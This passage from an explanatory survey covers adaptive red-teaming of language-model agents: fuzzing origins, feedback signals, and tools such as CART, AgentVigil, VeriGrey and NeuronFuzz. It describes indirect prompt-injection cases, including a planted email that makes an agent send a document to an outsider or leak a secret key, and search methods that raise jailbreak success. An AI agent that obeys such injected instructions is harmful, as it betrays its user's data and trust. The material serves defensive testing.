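# Adaptive adversarial testing of language model agents: feedback, varied starting cases and independent grading

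## What is adaptive adversarial testing of an AI agent?

Adaptive adversarial testing is a method of finding failures in an AI agent by attacking it many times and using the result of each attack to design the next. In a standard benchmark, by contrast, a tester writes every case in advance and gives the same cases to every system. Most of the work on adaptive testing concerns security, where the danger is that an outsider turns an agent against its user. Testers can also use the method to look for failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent taking more access to a user's files than its task requires. Practitioners call the wider activity of attacking a system to find its weaknesses "red teaming".

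An agent here is a language model that acts through tools over several steps, whereas a chat model receives text and returns text. The agent receives a task, calls a tool such as a browser, a file system or an email account, reads the result and calls another, until it produces a final answer. The model largely decides which steps to take. In their paper on *VeriGrey*, a tool for testing agents, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) place most current agents at a middle level of autonomy, where they plan and make decisions but people do not yet leave them to run with little supervision.

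Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the inbox. The assistant can search the user's files and list, open and send messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction for the assistant to find a certain document and send it to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, which consists of instructions hidden in material an agent reads and intended to redirect it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, at a time when researchers assumed that the attacker would be the person typing the prompt. They argued that feeding retrieved material to a model makes data harder to distinguish from instructions, since both arrive as ordinary language, and they identified assistants that read and send email as likely targets.

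Testers have since found this kind of failure in a product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case that the company's automated attacker found in its browser agent. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

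### The parts of a test

In a test system, the generator writes the planted email and is usually a language model itself. The target is the assistant that receives the email, and the grader decides whether the assistant went wrong. Names vary between papers. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework from Microsoft Research, calls these roles Challenger, Target and Judge.

Each planted email is one probe. While the assistant deals with it, the test system saves a trace of the user's request, every tool call with its details and result, and the final summary. In this example, the grader fails the assistant if the trace contains a call that sends the document to the outside address, and passes it otherwise.

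Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran nearly the same arrangement as a public contest, with people as the generator. The 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant which, at the easier levels, summarised the two or the ten most recent messages. An entry succeeded if it got past that level's defence and the assistant then called its email-sending tool with the right recipient and content. Contestants could not see what the assistant wrote, but they learned which objectives each entry had met, and there was no penalty for a failed entry.

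### Three rounds with the email assistant

Suppose the generator starts with a blunt order to forward the document. The assistant opens the email, flags it as suspicious in the summary, and sends nothing. The grader records a pass. A benchmark would stop there, but in an adaptive test the system stores the probe, the trace and the verdict, and gives all three to the generator before it writes again. The trace shows that the assistant read the email and recognised it as out of place, so the probe failed because of how the order was presented, not how it was delivered.

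The generator therefore keeps the goal and changes the presentation, so that the next email looks like part of the business the user asked about. This time the assistant searches for the document and opens it, then writes its summary without sending anything. By the grader's rule it has passed again. But the trace is different from the one before, and a generator that can read it will find that the email came close. (A generator that received only the word "pass" would have no way of knowing this, and how much a generator gets to see turns out to matter a good deal.)

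On its third attempt, the generator keeps the presentation the same and changes only what affects the last step. The assistant opens the document, sends it to the outside address, and then writes an ordinary summary of the inbox. The grader finds the call in the trace and records a failure.

The example is invented, but Zhang and colleagues report much the same progression in a VeriGrey run against Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The agent expressed suspicion of a stock injection and ignored it. When the injection was linked to the user's task, the agent attempted the attacker's task but didn't complete it. VeriGrey kept searching, tracking which tools the agent called under each version, and eventually found a version that made the agent reveal a secret key.

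A tester could also put the same three emails into a fixed test set and send them, unchanged, to every email assistant on the market. Every assistant would then face the same test, anyone could repeat it later, and a developer who had fixed the weakness could check that the fix holds. But if a rival assistant passes all three, the result covers only those emails, two of which were written in response to the original assistant's behavior. A generator working from the rival's traces would have written different emails, and the fixed test doesn't show how the rival would have handled them.

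In one example from NIST, the US standards agency, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. But when the agency's AI centre tried new attacks that testers had developed for the upgraded model, the attack success rate rose dramatically. Tailoring attacks to each agent makes scores harder to compare, because the agents no longer face the same tests.

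### Budgets and success rates

A budget limits how long the search can run. In the example it is three probes. The CART experiments (Zhang and colleagues) allowed 1,000 rounds per run for text-only models and 3,200 for agents, while the VeriGrey experiments (Zhang and colleagues) allowed at most 100 runs of the agent for each user task. These budgets are hard to compare because they count different things. OpenAI's automated attacker, for example, can try a draft on a simulated copy of the victim, read the resulting trace and revise the draft several times before committing to a final version, so counting only final versions would miss most of the work.

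An attack success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per goal. The email assistant failed on one probe out of three, so the success rate per attempt was 33 percent. The attacker had a single goal and reached it, so the success rate per goal was 100 percent. VeriGrey's main measure is a per-goal rate, the number of attack goals that the agent carried out at least once divided by the number of goals in that run of tests. Extra attempts can raise a per-goal rate but never lower it, while a per-attempt rate can rise or fall depending on how many of the later probes work.

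The definition of success matters just as much. Contestants in LLMail-Inject produced 208,095 distinct emails. About 29,000 (roughly 14 percent) made the assistant call the tool as the attacker wanted, but only about 3,000 (1.4 percent) also escaped detection. Abdelnabi and colleagues count only these 3,000 as end-to-end successes. That is reasonable for judging a whole system with its defences on, but the larger number is more useful for judging how easily the model itself can be manipulated.

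None of these rates measures prevalence, which is how often a failure occurs in a stated population of real uses. The three emails were not sampled from real inboxes, and the generator wrote two of them because there was reason to expect each to work better than the one before.

### Why agents are harder to test than chat models

Any harm from a chat model is in its reply, which a grader can read. The email assistant did its damage halfway through the task and then wrote a summary that showed nothing wrong. A grader that saw only the summary would have passed it in all three rounds, so graders of agents need the trace. Testers also need a safe place for the agent to take harmful actions. CART supplies imitation tools for email, files, databases and the like, which record each call and return a prepared answer without touching a real mailbox or disk.

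Testing must also account for the state an agent carries forward. Whatever the assistant reads early in a task stays in its context, so a single planted email can affect a decision many steps later. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, and Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can plant material there that changes the agent's behaviour in future sessions. A test that always starts with a clean memory and ends after one task cannot find that kind of failure. But if the test never resets the agent, the second probe runs on an assistant that the first has already altered, and the generator may wrongly attribute the first probe's effect to its new wording. LLMail-Inject avoided this at its retrieval levels by adding each contestant's email to the database without carrying over anything from earlier entries, which kept the results clean but excluded attacks that build up over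 time.

An agent's score on the same task can also vary by chance. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which sets agents professional tasks in business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task that its testers ran three times per model. One model, Qwen, scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, and *SaaS-Bench* concludes that such a model can look strong or weak depending on which single run the tester picks. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, does not eliminate this variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs and found that results still varied at temperature zero, where in theory they should not, because the software that runs the model and the environment around it also introduce variation. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small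 early difference then grew into a different approach to the whole problem.

Both studies measured ordinary competence rather than resistance to attack, but variation between runs affects attack tests too, and adaptive tests more than fixed ones. The blunt order in round one might have worked if sent again, in which case the generator abandoned a good probe and based all its later choices on a misreading. The email that worked in round three might work only one time in twenty. Repeating each probe would settle these questions, but repeats use up budget that could go to new probes, and there is no obviously right way to divide it.

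### Origins in software testing

People were attacking programs with machine-generated inputs long before language models existed. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* traces "fuzzing" to a project that Barton Miller set his graduate operating-systems class in 1988. The method was to feed random characters to ordinary programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So reported that they could crash 25 to 33 percent of the utility programs on any version of UNIX they tested. They deliberately set a low standard, under which a program passed unless it crashed or hung, even if its response made no sense.

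Random characters learn nothing from one run to the next. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made feedback a standard part of fuzzing, and AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, the documentation of its successor, sets out the loop:

1. Load some starting files into a queue.
2. Take the next file and trim it as far as possible without changing how the program behaves.
3. Mutate the file repeatedly, running the program on each variant.
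4. Add to the queue any variant that sends the program through a transition between states that no earlier input had produced.
5. Return to the queue for another file.

AFL++ keeps a variant that reaches a new part of the program, even if it causes no crash, because variants made from it may get further. The email that led the assistant to open the document but not send it would have been kept for the same reason. AFL++ also measures how consistently a program behaves when it receives identical input. Most programs score 100 percent. According to the documentation, when a program is badly inconsistent, it is hard to tell the real effects of a changed input from phantom ones, and agents generally have this problem from the start.

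Miller's crash test did not have to check whether a program's output was correct, but most tests do, because a program can finish without crashing and still give the wrong answer. Software engineers call any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. The difficulty of obtaining one is the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, found that researchers had made great progress in generating inputs automatically but much less in checking the results, so a person often still had to check them.

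An oracle takes a sequence of actions performed on a system, together with the system's observed responses, and returns true (acceptable) or false (unacceptable). For some sequences it may return nothing. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable. It is hard to achieve both, as shown by the email assistant that sent a document to an outside address without being asked. A rule that checks only for mail to that address is unsound, because it would accept an assistant that sent the document somewhere else. A rule against sending any mail would catch this but is incomplete, because the user may sometimes ask the assistant to send an email. Sending email is normal behavior for the assistant, so a crash report would not reveal that this email was wrong because the user had not asked for it.

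Researchers brought the fuzzing loop and its oracle to language models in 2023 and 2024. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system modelled on AFL that searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to answer a question it would normally refuse. Its seeds, or starting cases, were templates that people had written and shared online. The system picked a template, altered it, inserted a harmful question and sent the result to the model. A separate model then judged whether the jailbreak had worked. The system added successful templates to the pool and discarded the rest, including near misses, which made its rule stricter than AFL's. It repeated these steps until it had used up its budget of queries. Even when all the starting templates had failed, the search found ones that worked against ChatGPT and Llama-2.

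In *PROMPTFUZZ*, Yu, Shao and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to prompt injection and wrote an explicit oracle into the algorithm. Their system tried to make a model reveal information from its developer's instructions or produce an output the attacker chose. They entered its best prompts in a public competition and within two hours placed seventh among more than 4,000 accounts.

Both systems attacked models that answer in text, where one reply contained all the evidence. Agents required a further change. AFL is guided by the code paths a program executes, but an agent may execute the same code whether it reads a file or overwrites one, so those paths don't reliably show what it did. In 2026, VeriGrey replaced them with the sequence of tool calls the agent makes.

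When testing conventional software, a fuzzer uses new paths through the code to guide its search, identifies failures by crashes, and produces a list of bugs to fix. An adaptive test of an agent has no ready-made equivalents, so its designers must decide what feedback guides the search, who judges whether a failure occurred, and what the resulting number means.

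## How do earlier results choose the next test?

A generator can adapt only to the information it receives from earlier tests, which researchers call the feedback signal. A bare "pass" would not have shown how close the second email to the assistant came to succeeding. Test systems differ in which signal they use and how they use it.

### What each signal reveals

The table lists seven signals, roughly from the least revealing to the most.

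| Signal | What the tester needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | A way to check the outcome, such as looking in the attacker's inbox | All unsuccessful probes look the same, and a lucky success looks like a reliable one |
| Graded score | A grader with a scale | The search drifts towards whatever the grader scores too highly |
| Written verdict | A person or LLM judge who explains the grade | A plausible but wrong explanation leads the generator to change the wrong thing |
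| The target's reply | Ordinary use of the agent | The reply may leave out what the agent did, as the inbox summary did |
| Tool-call trace | A log of the agent's tool calls | Unfamiliar behaviour may be no closer to harm |
| Distance to a sensitive operation | The agent's source code | A run can come close in the code while the model remains unwilling to take the last step |
| Internal activations | The model's weights | The reading accompanies failure in past cases but is not itself a failure |

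The order is approximate because the signals show different things. Code distance can show exactly how far a run got but not why the agent stopped, which the agent might explain in its reply. Access usually determines which signal a tester uses. An outsider testing a commercial assistant has at most the first four signals. A company that builds an agent on another company's model can also log tool calls and measure distances in its own code, but it cannot read the model's activations.

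The search uses the last three signals to rank unsuccessful probes and continue from the more promising ones. These signals do not establish that an agent did anything wrong, so a separate check still has to confirm a success.

### One round of CART

CART, the framework that Microsoft Research published in September 2026, combines several of these signals. Before a run, the tester supplies a list of risk categories (what can go wrong) and a list of strategies (how to build a test for it). The default lists have twelve entries each. The categories include prompt injection, hallucination and "permission creep", where an agent takes more access than it needs. The strategies include applying pressure, planting misleading context and testing variants of an earlier probe. Zhang and colleagues divide each round into seven steps:

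1. The memory summarises the tests, failures, scores and recent evidence for each category.
2. A selection rule picks a category and a strategy.
3. The system looks for a related case in its store of seeds.
4. The Challenger, CART's generator, writes a probe and describes the safe behaviour it expects.
5. The Target answers or, if it is an agent, works through the task with imitation tools.
6. The Judge decides whether the Target failed. It also rates the severity, the "blast radius" (how far the damage would spread), the reproducibility and its own confidence, quotes its evidence and suggests a follow-up test.
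7. The system computes a risk score, saves the whole record and updates the memory.

The risk score is a weighted average on a scale that goes up to 5. In the experiments, severity counted for 35 percent, blast radius for 25 percent, and reproducibility and confidence for 20 percent each. A failure with severity 4, blast radius 3, reproducibility 4 and 90 percent confidence would score 3.85. But every pass scores zero, however close the Target came to failing, so the second email in the example would have scored the same as the first. In CART, the Challenger can identify near misses only from excerpts of earlier responses and the Judge's reasons.

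A round takes about three model calls, or more if the Target uses tools. The rounds within a run must happen in order because each depends on the previous result, but a tester can carry out several runs at once.

### Thompson sampling

The selection rule has to balance probing known weaknesses against searching for new ones. If CART tests only the categories that have already produced failures, it may never discover a worse weakness elsewhere, but spreading its tests evenly wastes most of them on categories where the Target is sound. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts.

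CART uses a standard solution, Thompson sampling. For each risk category *r*, let *n* be the number of tests so far and *f* the number of failures. The system draws a random number θ from a Beta distribution,

θ(r) ~ Beta(f + 1, (n − f) + 1),

and tests the category with the highest draw. A Beta distribution describes how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is, here as the category's true failure rate. Its mean is (f + 1) / (n + 2). With few tests the distribution is wide and the draws vary greatly, and as results accumulate it narrows around the observed rate.

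Suppose that three categories stand as follows.

| Failures so far | Distribution | Mean draw | Chance of the highest draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 12 tests | Beta(1, 13) | 0.07 | under 1% |
| 2 in 5 tests | Beta(3, 4) | 0.43 | 64% |
| 0 in 1 test | Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 36% |

Two of the categories have no failures, but the rule treats them very differently. Twelve clean tests are decent evidence that a category is sound, while one is almost no evidence, so the rule still picks the barely tested category in more than a third of draws. If that category's next test is also clean, its chance of being picked falls to 24 percent, and after five clean tests in all, to 9 percent. A rule that always chose the category with the highest observed failure rate would have kept testing the middle category and never tested the others again.

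The rule counts failures but ignores their severity, and its formula does not use the risk scores. A category with frequent minor failures can therefore take the budget from one with rare but disastrous failures. The rule also treats each category's failure rate as fixed, although the Challenger is learning and its tenth probe in a category may be much better than its first. If the Judge wrongly fails safe answers in one category, the rule will keep choosing that category.

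CART uses Thompson sampling in only some rounds. In the main experiments, it reserved every fourth test for a probe based on a stored case. It also began by testing each category once, to get results to compare. After that, it chose categories by sampling, and in 55 percent of the remaining rounds it used only strategies meant for following up a weakness.

Zhang and colleagues report a 99-round run of this rule against a strong chat model. The first 12 rounds tested each of the 12 categories once and found no failures, so the rule still weighted them all equally. The first failure came in round 13, in "cascading hallucination", where a model treats an earlier falsehood as true and builds on it. With one failure in two tests, that category's mean draw rose from 0.33 to 0.50. Of the 87 rounds after the initial scan, 58 tested the two categories where the model proved weakest, compared with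 14 or 15 under an even split. The highest risk score in the run was 4.37.

So the budget moved as the designers intended, but a single run without a comparison can't show whether another rule would have found more. Concentrating the budget also risks repetition. 58 probes in two categories could easily become 58 versions of one success, and CART relies on a separate variety rule to prevent that.

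### Searching with only success or failure

In *AGENTVIGIL*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) study the least informative signal in the table. Their attacker uses indirect prompt injection and cannot see the agent's reasoning or tool calls. It learns only whether the attack worked, for instance by checking whether a stolen message arrived. The researchers warn that such a sparse signal can reduce a search to random guessing.

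AgentVigil gets more informative feedback by testing reusable templates instead of single attacks. Each template has blanks for the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the system can try it on many combinations of the two. Repeated trials give a success rate instead of a single pass or fail, so a template that works on four tasks out of twenty can be ranked above one that works on none. AgentVigil adds a bonus to this rate when a template succeeds on tasks that had resisted every earlier template, so that the search doesn't concentrate on tasks that were easy from the start.

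The system then has to choose which template to alter next. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of options and relies on trial results to decide which branch to extend. Every template is a point on the tree, attached to the template it came from. AgentVigil ranks the points with a formula called UCB1, which in its standard form is

average score + √(2 ln N / n),

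where *N* is the total number of visits and *n* the number of visits to that point. The second term is a reward for neglect. With 30 visits in total, a template that averages 0.4 over ten visits gets 1.22, and one that averages only 0.2 over two visits gets 2.04, so AgentVigil would alter the weaker but less explored template. Visits to a template also count as visits to its ancestors, and a whole line of descent therefore loses its bonus as the search works through it. Thompson sampling leaves the choice to a random draw, whereas UCB1 always gives the same answer for the same record.

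After AgentVigil picks a template, a small language model shortens it, expands it, rephrases it, combines it with another or writes a similar one. AgentVigil chooses among these operations at random, then runs each new template on a sample of the tasks, scores it and adds it to the tree.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on two public benchmarks and counted a task as broken once an attack succeeded on it. AgentDojo simulates assistants that handle email, banking, travel and messaging, and in VWA-adv agents use websites.

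| Benchmark and agent's model | Benchmark's own attacks | AgentVigil's starting templates | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

The total gain is large, but much of it came from the collected templates, before the search used any feedback. On AgentDojo, the templates account for 25 of the 33 percentage points and the search for 8. On VWA-adv, the two contribute about equally. Progress during the search depended on both the method of choosing templates and the quality of the starting set. When Wang and colleagues replaced the scoring and tree search with a random choice of template, progress became markedly slower. When they kept the search but started it from the benchmark's own attacks, progress stopped after about four of the ten iterations.

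The templates AgentVigil learned were also specific to the agent that supplied the feedback. The five that worked best against o3-mini succeeded on 65 percent of tasks not used in the search, compared with 34 percent for the benchmark's attacks. The same templates did worse than the benchmark's attacks against GPT-4o (19 percent compared with 25) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4 percent compared with 8). Templates learned on an undefended agent also did poorly once Wang and colleagues added a defence that repeats the user's instructions after every tool call. Their success rate fell from 71 percent to 12, below the 21 percent of the benchmark's attacks. To test a defended agent, a developer therefore has to run the search on that agent with its defence in place.

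### Scores and written notes

A judge that reads the conversation can give more feedback than a yes or no. Komoravolu and Mrini (2026), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, built a system that examines an agent's code, interviews its developer and searches the literature for likely weaknesses. It then tests each suspected weakness in a separate series of conversations, playing a user with a particular personality and goal. After each conversation, an LLM judge scores how well the agent coped, from 1 to 10, and writes down what it observed.

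The score sets the difficulty of the next test, which also runs from 1 to 10 and starts at 5.5. If a test of difficulty *d* produced a score *s*, the system computes

q = d + 3 × (2σ((s − 5.5) / 2) − 1),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The curve limits any change to 3 points, and the system also keeps *q* between 1 and 10. The next difficulty is the average of *q* over all tests so far, each weighted by e^(−|s − 5.5| / 3). Tests that were far too easy or far too hard count for less, because they reveal little about where the agent's limit lies.

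Suppose an agent scores 8 on the first test, which sets the next difficulty at 7.2. If it then scores 4, the difficulty would drop to 6.1 based on that test alone, but averaging in the earlier result gives 6.5. The difficulty moves towards the point where the agent begins to struggle. By default the system runs only three tests per weakness, which gives it few chances to find that point, particularly as an agent's score on the same task can vary by chance.

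The written observations go into the prompt for the next test so that the system can follow up on something specific the agent did, which it couldn't do from a difficulty level alone.

Komoravolu and Mrini compared the automated system's results with those of ten professional annotators who tested the same two agents, a travel planner and a writer of Wikipedia-style articles. The automated run took 20 to 30 minutes, and the human round took ten days. Both methods found many of the same functional problems. But five annotators complained about the travel planner's tone and three about the article writer's, while the automated system reported no tone problems in either. Seven annotators found that the travel planner lost track of context or contradicted itself, but the system gave it a fairly high score in that area, 7.2 out of 10. More rounds would not have helped, because a search cannot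 move towards failures that its judge does not detect.

The model that generates each test also judges it, which Komoravolu and Mrini acknowledge is somewhat circular. They found this necessary because judging requires information about what the test was for, but it means that the model's misconceptions can shape the test, the score and the next test.

### Signals from inside the agent

The tools that borrow most from software fuzzing take their feedback from the running agent. For VeriGrey, Zhang and colleagues add a small amount of code to the agent to record each tool call and its details, and they use the sequence of calls to guide testing. They keep an injection for further mutation if it produces a sequence that no earlier injection had produced. They also give it up to three extra mutations: one for a tool the agent had not used before, one for a new transition between two tools and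 one for a new sequence. The email that made the assistant open the document would have received all three if nothing had made the assistant do so before.

However, new behavior is only a proxy for progress. An agent that tries an irrelevant tool has also done something new, and because the record includes each call's arguments, reading the same file from a different starting point could count as new too. The proxy seems to work best when an attack requires many steps. Without the feedback, VeriGrey's success rate on AgentDojo fell from 70.7 to 59.6 percent of all attack goals, and from 43.3 to 21.6 percent of the hard ones.

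A tester who has the agent's source code can aim at a more specific target. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFuzz, which looks for "taint-style" vulnerabilities. These are paths by which an attacker's text can reach a dangerous operation in the code, such as one that executes commands. Fuzzing aimed at a chosen place in a program is called "directed" fuzzing, and it usually measures distance, or how near a run came to that place. AgentFuzz scores prompts on both distance and meaning. Meaning matters because a language model reads the prompt and decides which functions to call, so it must interpret the prompt as a request for the right function before the prompt can reach the code behind it.

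AgentFuzz has a model write ordinary-language prompts for each of the agent's functions, then changes either the function a prompt calls for or the arguments it supplies. It found 34 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the 20 widely used open-source agents tested. By the time of publication, 23 had entries in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws. These results are easier to trust than a judge's verdict because a developer can find the faulty line of code and fix it. But directed fuzzing finds only what its designers mark as sensitive. The email assistant's failure would be hard to find this way, because sending email is one of its normal functions. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* extends the method to another marked danger, prompts that make an agent use up its computing resources.

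In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) read the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. They test chat models for jailbreaks. A well-trained model refuses nearly every attempt, so a search guided by replies has little to show which attempt came closest to success. Xu and colleagues argue that a larger budget doesn't solve this because it only produces more refusals.

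NeuronFuzz first learns which neuron activations indicate that a model has recognized a harmful request. It compares activations for harmful and harmless requests inside the same jailbreak template, so that the difference comes from the request, not the template's style. It keeps the neurons that respond consistently to harm and trains a simple classifier on them, which outputs an "alarm score" between 0 and 1. This score is available once the model has read the whole prompt, before it starts writing a reply, so the search can compare thousands of candidate prompts without generating replies. NeuronFuzz generates one reply at the end to check whether the best candidate works.

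On three of the models, Xu and colleagues sorted 4,000 jailbreak attempts by alarm score and found that the success rate rose steadily as the score fell (rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.98). Calculating the score's gradients shows which words in the template affect it most, and a second language model proposes natural replacements for them.

An experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, compared different signals for choosing the next test. Each version of the search had the same starting templates and candidate budget, and was scored by the share of harmful questions for which it found a working jailbreak.

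| Feedback | Words to change | Questions with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure of the reply | Random | 4% |
| Alarm score | Random | 21% |
| Alarm score | Chosen by gradients | 99% |

The richer signal helped when it only ranked candidates, but it helped far more when it also directed the changes. These conditions are close to the most favorable for an internal signal, because the starting templates never succeeded on this model and the yes-or-no version had almost no successes to learn from. Xu and colleagues also could not check how closely success tracks the score on GPT-OSS-20B, because only about 14 of the 4,000 attempts on that model succeeded.

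They also deliberately built worse versions of the signal, using a Llama model. One version, which chose its neurons by a simpler statistic, distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones nearly as well as the original, with an AUROC of 0.974 compared with 0.989 (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one). But the search it guided succeeded on 82 percent of questions instead of 100 percent. The success rate was 74 percent with a version that learned only from plain prompts, without jailbreak templates, and 16 percent with randomly chosen neurons. A signal that labels clear cases well can still guide a search poorly, because the search mostly deals with unclear cases.

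Applying this to agents would require more than access to the weights. A jailbreak prompt arrives all at once, so the model's reaction can be measured immediately. But an agent may show no unusual reaction to a planted email and then make a harmful tool call many steps later, so a measurement taken when it reads the email could miss the decision to make that call.

### Searching along the edges of a policy

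Not every adaptive search should pursue failures. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service agents, which must follow a company's rules. Each rule divides requests into two groups that the agent must treat differently. For example, a banking agent may change an account only after the customer correctly gives two of four personal details, so it should make the change for a customer who gives two and refuse if the customer gives only one. Software testers have long placed tests on either side of the boundary between such groups, where programs often go wrong.

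AdaT² tests an agent whose rules it cannot see. It holds exploratory conversations with the agent and extracts statements about the rules from the replies, often from the agent's explanations for refusing a request. It then combines a statement with one of 91 instructions for altering a test, such as leaving out a required detail, which can change whether the rules allow the request. In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions made 11,466 pairs, of which a run could try at most 400.

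AdaT² chooses the statement least similar to those it has already used. It chooses an instruction with Bayes-UCB, a relative of Thompson sampling. Bayes-UCB also keeps Beta distributions for each option, but it uses a high percentile of each distribution instead of a random draw. This percentile is the 90th at the ninth attempt and rises towards the 100th. AdaT² keeps two distributions for each instruction, one for how often the instruction applies to a statement and one for the verdicts on the resulting tests. It multiplies the two percentile values and halves the result for every earlier attempt with that instruction, to avoid overusing it.

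It rewards verdicts in the opposite way to CART. A pass earns the full reward, an inconclusive verdict half, and a failure nothing. Lin and colleagues reason that the agent obeys its rules most of the time, so a failed test often means that the test was wrong or the judge made a mistake. A pass suggests that the test's expectation matches the real rule. They want a collection of sound tests that a company can rerun whenever it changes the agent, so a steady supply of passes is useful.

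An instruction that exposes real faults loses reward for doing so, but AdaT² still found some. Of 15 failures on valid tests of the original agents, a human expert confirmed 12 as faults in the agent, and 10 of those came from the altered tests. Lin and colleagues also made 16 copies of the agents, each with one rule changed. The AdaT² tests detected all eight changes in an airline agent and four of eight in a retail agent. An earlier method that selects all its targets in advance detected five in the airline agent and two in the retail agent, though it used less than a third as many tests.

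Lin and colleagues then compared how many attempts different selection rules needed to produce 50 altered tests. AdaT² needed 52 for the airline agent and 53 for the retail agent, while random choice needed about 20 more. Thompson sampling needed one more attempt than AdaT² for the airline agent and six more for the retail agent. A version that never updated its ranking needed about as few attempts as AdaT², so most of the saving seems to have come from a sensible initial estimate of which instructions usually apply, rather than from learning during the run. The share of valid tests from that version was eight percentage points lower for the airline agent, but with only three runs per rule, this difference is uncertain.

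### Choosing where to test and rewriting the probe

These systems can use feedback to choose what to test next, which may be a risk category, a template or an instruction. They can also use it to shape the text of the next probe. CART separates these two steps. Thompson sampling chooses the category, and the Challenger writes the probe after reading excerpts from earlier results.

AgentVigil uses feedback only in its tree search, to choose a template, and then alters that template without considering why it failed. AdaT² is similar, since its writing model receives the chosen pair and some recent tests but not the verdicts on them. VeriGrey uses tool calls both to decide which injections to keep and as input to the model that rewrites them. NeuronFuzz uses the alarm score to select a template and the score's gradients to choose the words.

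When a search stalls, it matters whether the problem is the choice of category or the probes themselves. A few counts per category are enough to choose where to test next. Rewriting a probe requires information about what went wrong, which usually means words, a trace or something like a gradient. If the generator has found the right category but its probes keep failing, a better selection rule will only send it back there more often. More detailed verdicts won't help much when the generator is already writing excellent probes for a category where the agent is sound.

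### Searching during the test and training beforehand

The systems described so far all store what they learn during a run in counts, trees and other records, without changing the weights of the model that writes the probes. An auditor can read these records afterwards to see why the system chose a particular test. A new run starts from scratch unless someone supplies the old records.

The alternative is to train the generator by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and adjusts its weights to make similar attempts more likely. Zhang and colleagues contrast CART with AdvGRPO, which trains an attacking and a defending model together in this way. RedHit uses a related kind of training to learn stronger prompt injections over successive rounds. A trained generator can apply what it has learned from its first probe of a new target, whereas a test-time search would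 have to begin with a scan. But the tester has to pay for the training and have a model whose weights can be changed. What the generator learns is also spread across those weights, where it is hard to read.

Sparse feedback is also a problem for training, because an attacker that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Testers can combine training with adaptation during a test. For example, RedHit or AdvGRPO could serve as the Challenger inside CART. Training would give the attacker its skill, and Thompson sampling would select where to apply it. OpenAI already combines training and adaptation in its automated attacker, which it trained by reinforcement learning and which revises its drafts during a test.

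## Where do the first test cases come from, and how are later ones kept varied?

An adaptive search makes most of its new test cases by altering earlier ones, so it mainly tries cases similar to the ones it started with. AgentVigil's search, for example, soon stalled when it started from a benchmark's attacks.

Feedback narrows the search further because it leads to more probes like those that already succeeded. In CART's agent tests, Zhang and colleagues found that one category, malicious tool registration, dominated both the tests and the failures. In this kind of attack, an attacker offers the agent a rogue tool that looks useful.

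Suppose a tester sends 100 probes to each of two email assistants. The first assistant forwards documents when an email looks like part of the user's business. The search finds this weakness early and uses most of its probes on rewordings of that email, 40 of which work. The second assistant fails on only five probes, but for five unrelated reasons. The attack success rate per attempt is 40 percent for the first assistant and 5 percent for the second, so the first looks eight times worse. But all 40 of its failures come from one known weakness, and a good fix would remove them all, while the second assistant needs five separate fixes.

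The 40 successes show the developer that the weakness doesn't depend on exact wording, but ten would have shown this nearly as well. The other probes could have tested parts of the first assistant that the search never reached, where it may have the same five weaknesses as the other assistant.

### Sources of seeds

Zhang and colleagues gave CART 4,090 seeds, about 93 percent of them from public benchmarks. Benchmarks are plentiful, they usually state what counts as a failure, and other testers can start from the same cases. However, developers can train on published cases, deliberately or not, and a model that refuses a familiar case may still fail on a variant. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) test agents that work with business software. They keep their scenarios private because the scores would start to measure memorisation if the scenarios entered training data.

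Fifty-seven of CART's seeds came from incident case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. A test built from a case study is based on an attack that someone has carried out. But there are few case studies, they cover only what someone noticed and reported, and a tester has to turn each one into a test with a task and a rule for what counts as failure.

People can also write seeds themselves, using what they know about a product and its users. This is slow, and the seeds reflect only what the writers thought of. Collecting cases from many people helps with both problems. GPTFUZZER, for example, collected jailbreak templates that users had shared online.

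Most of these cases were written for another system or for no particular system. An agent that controls door locks can fail in ways that no email benchmark covers. A tester can instead give a language model a description of the agent's tools and prompt it to identify what could go wrong with them.

### SIRAJ: outcomes first, then action paths

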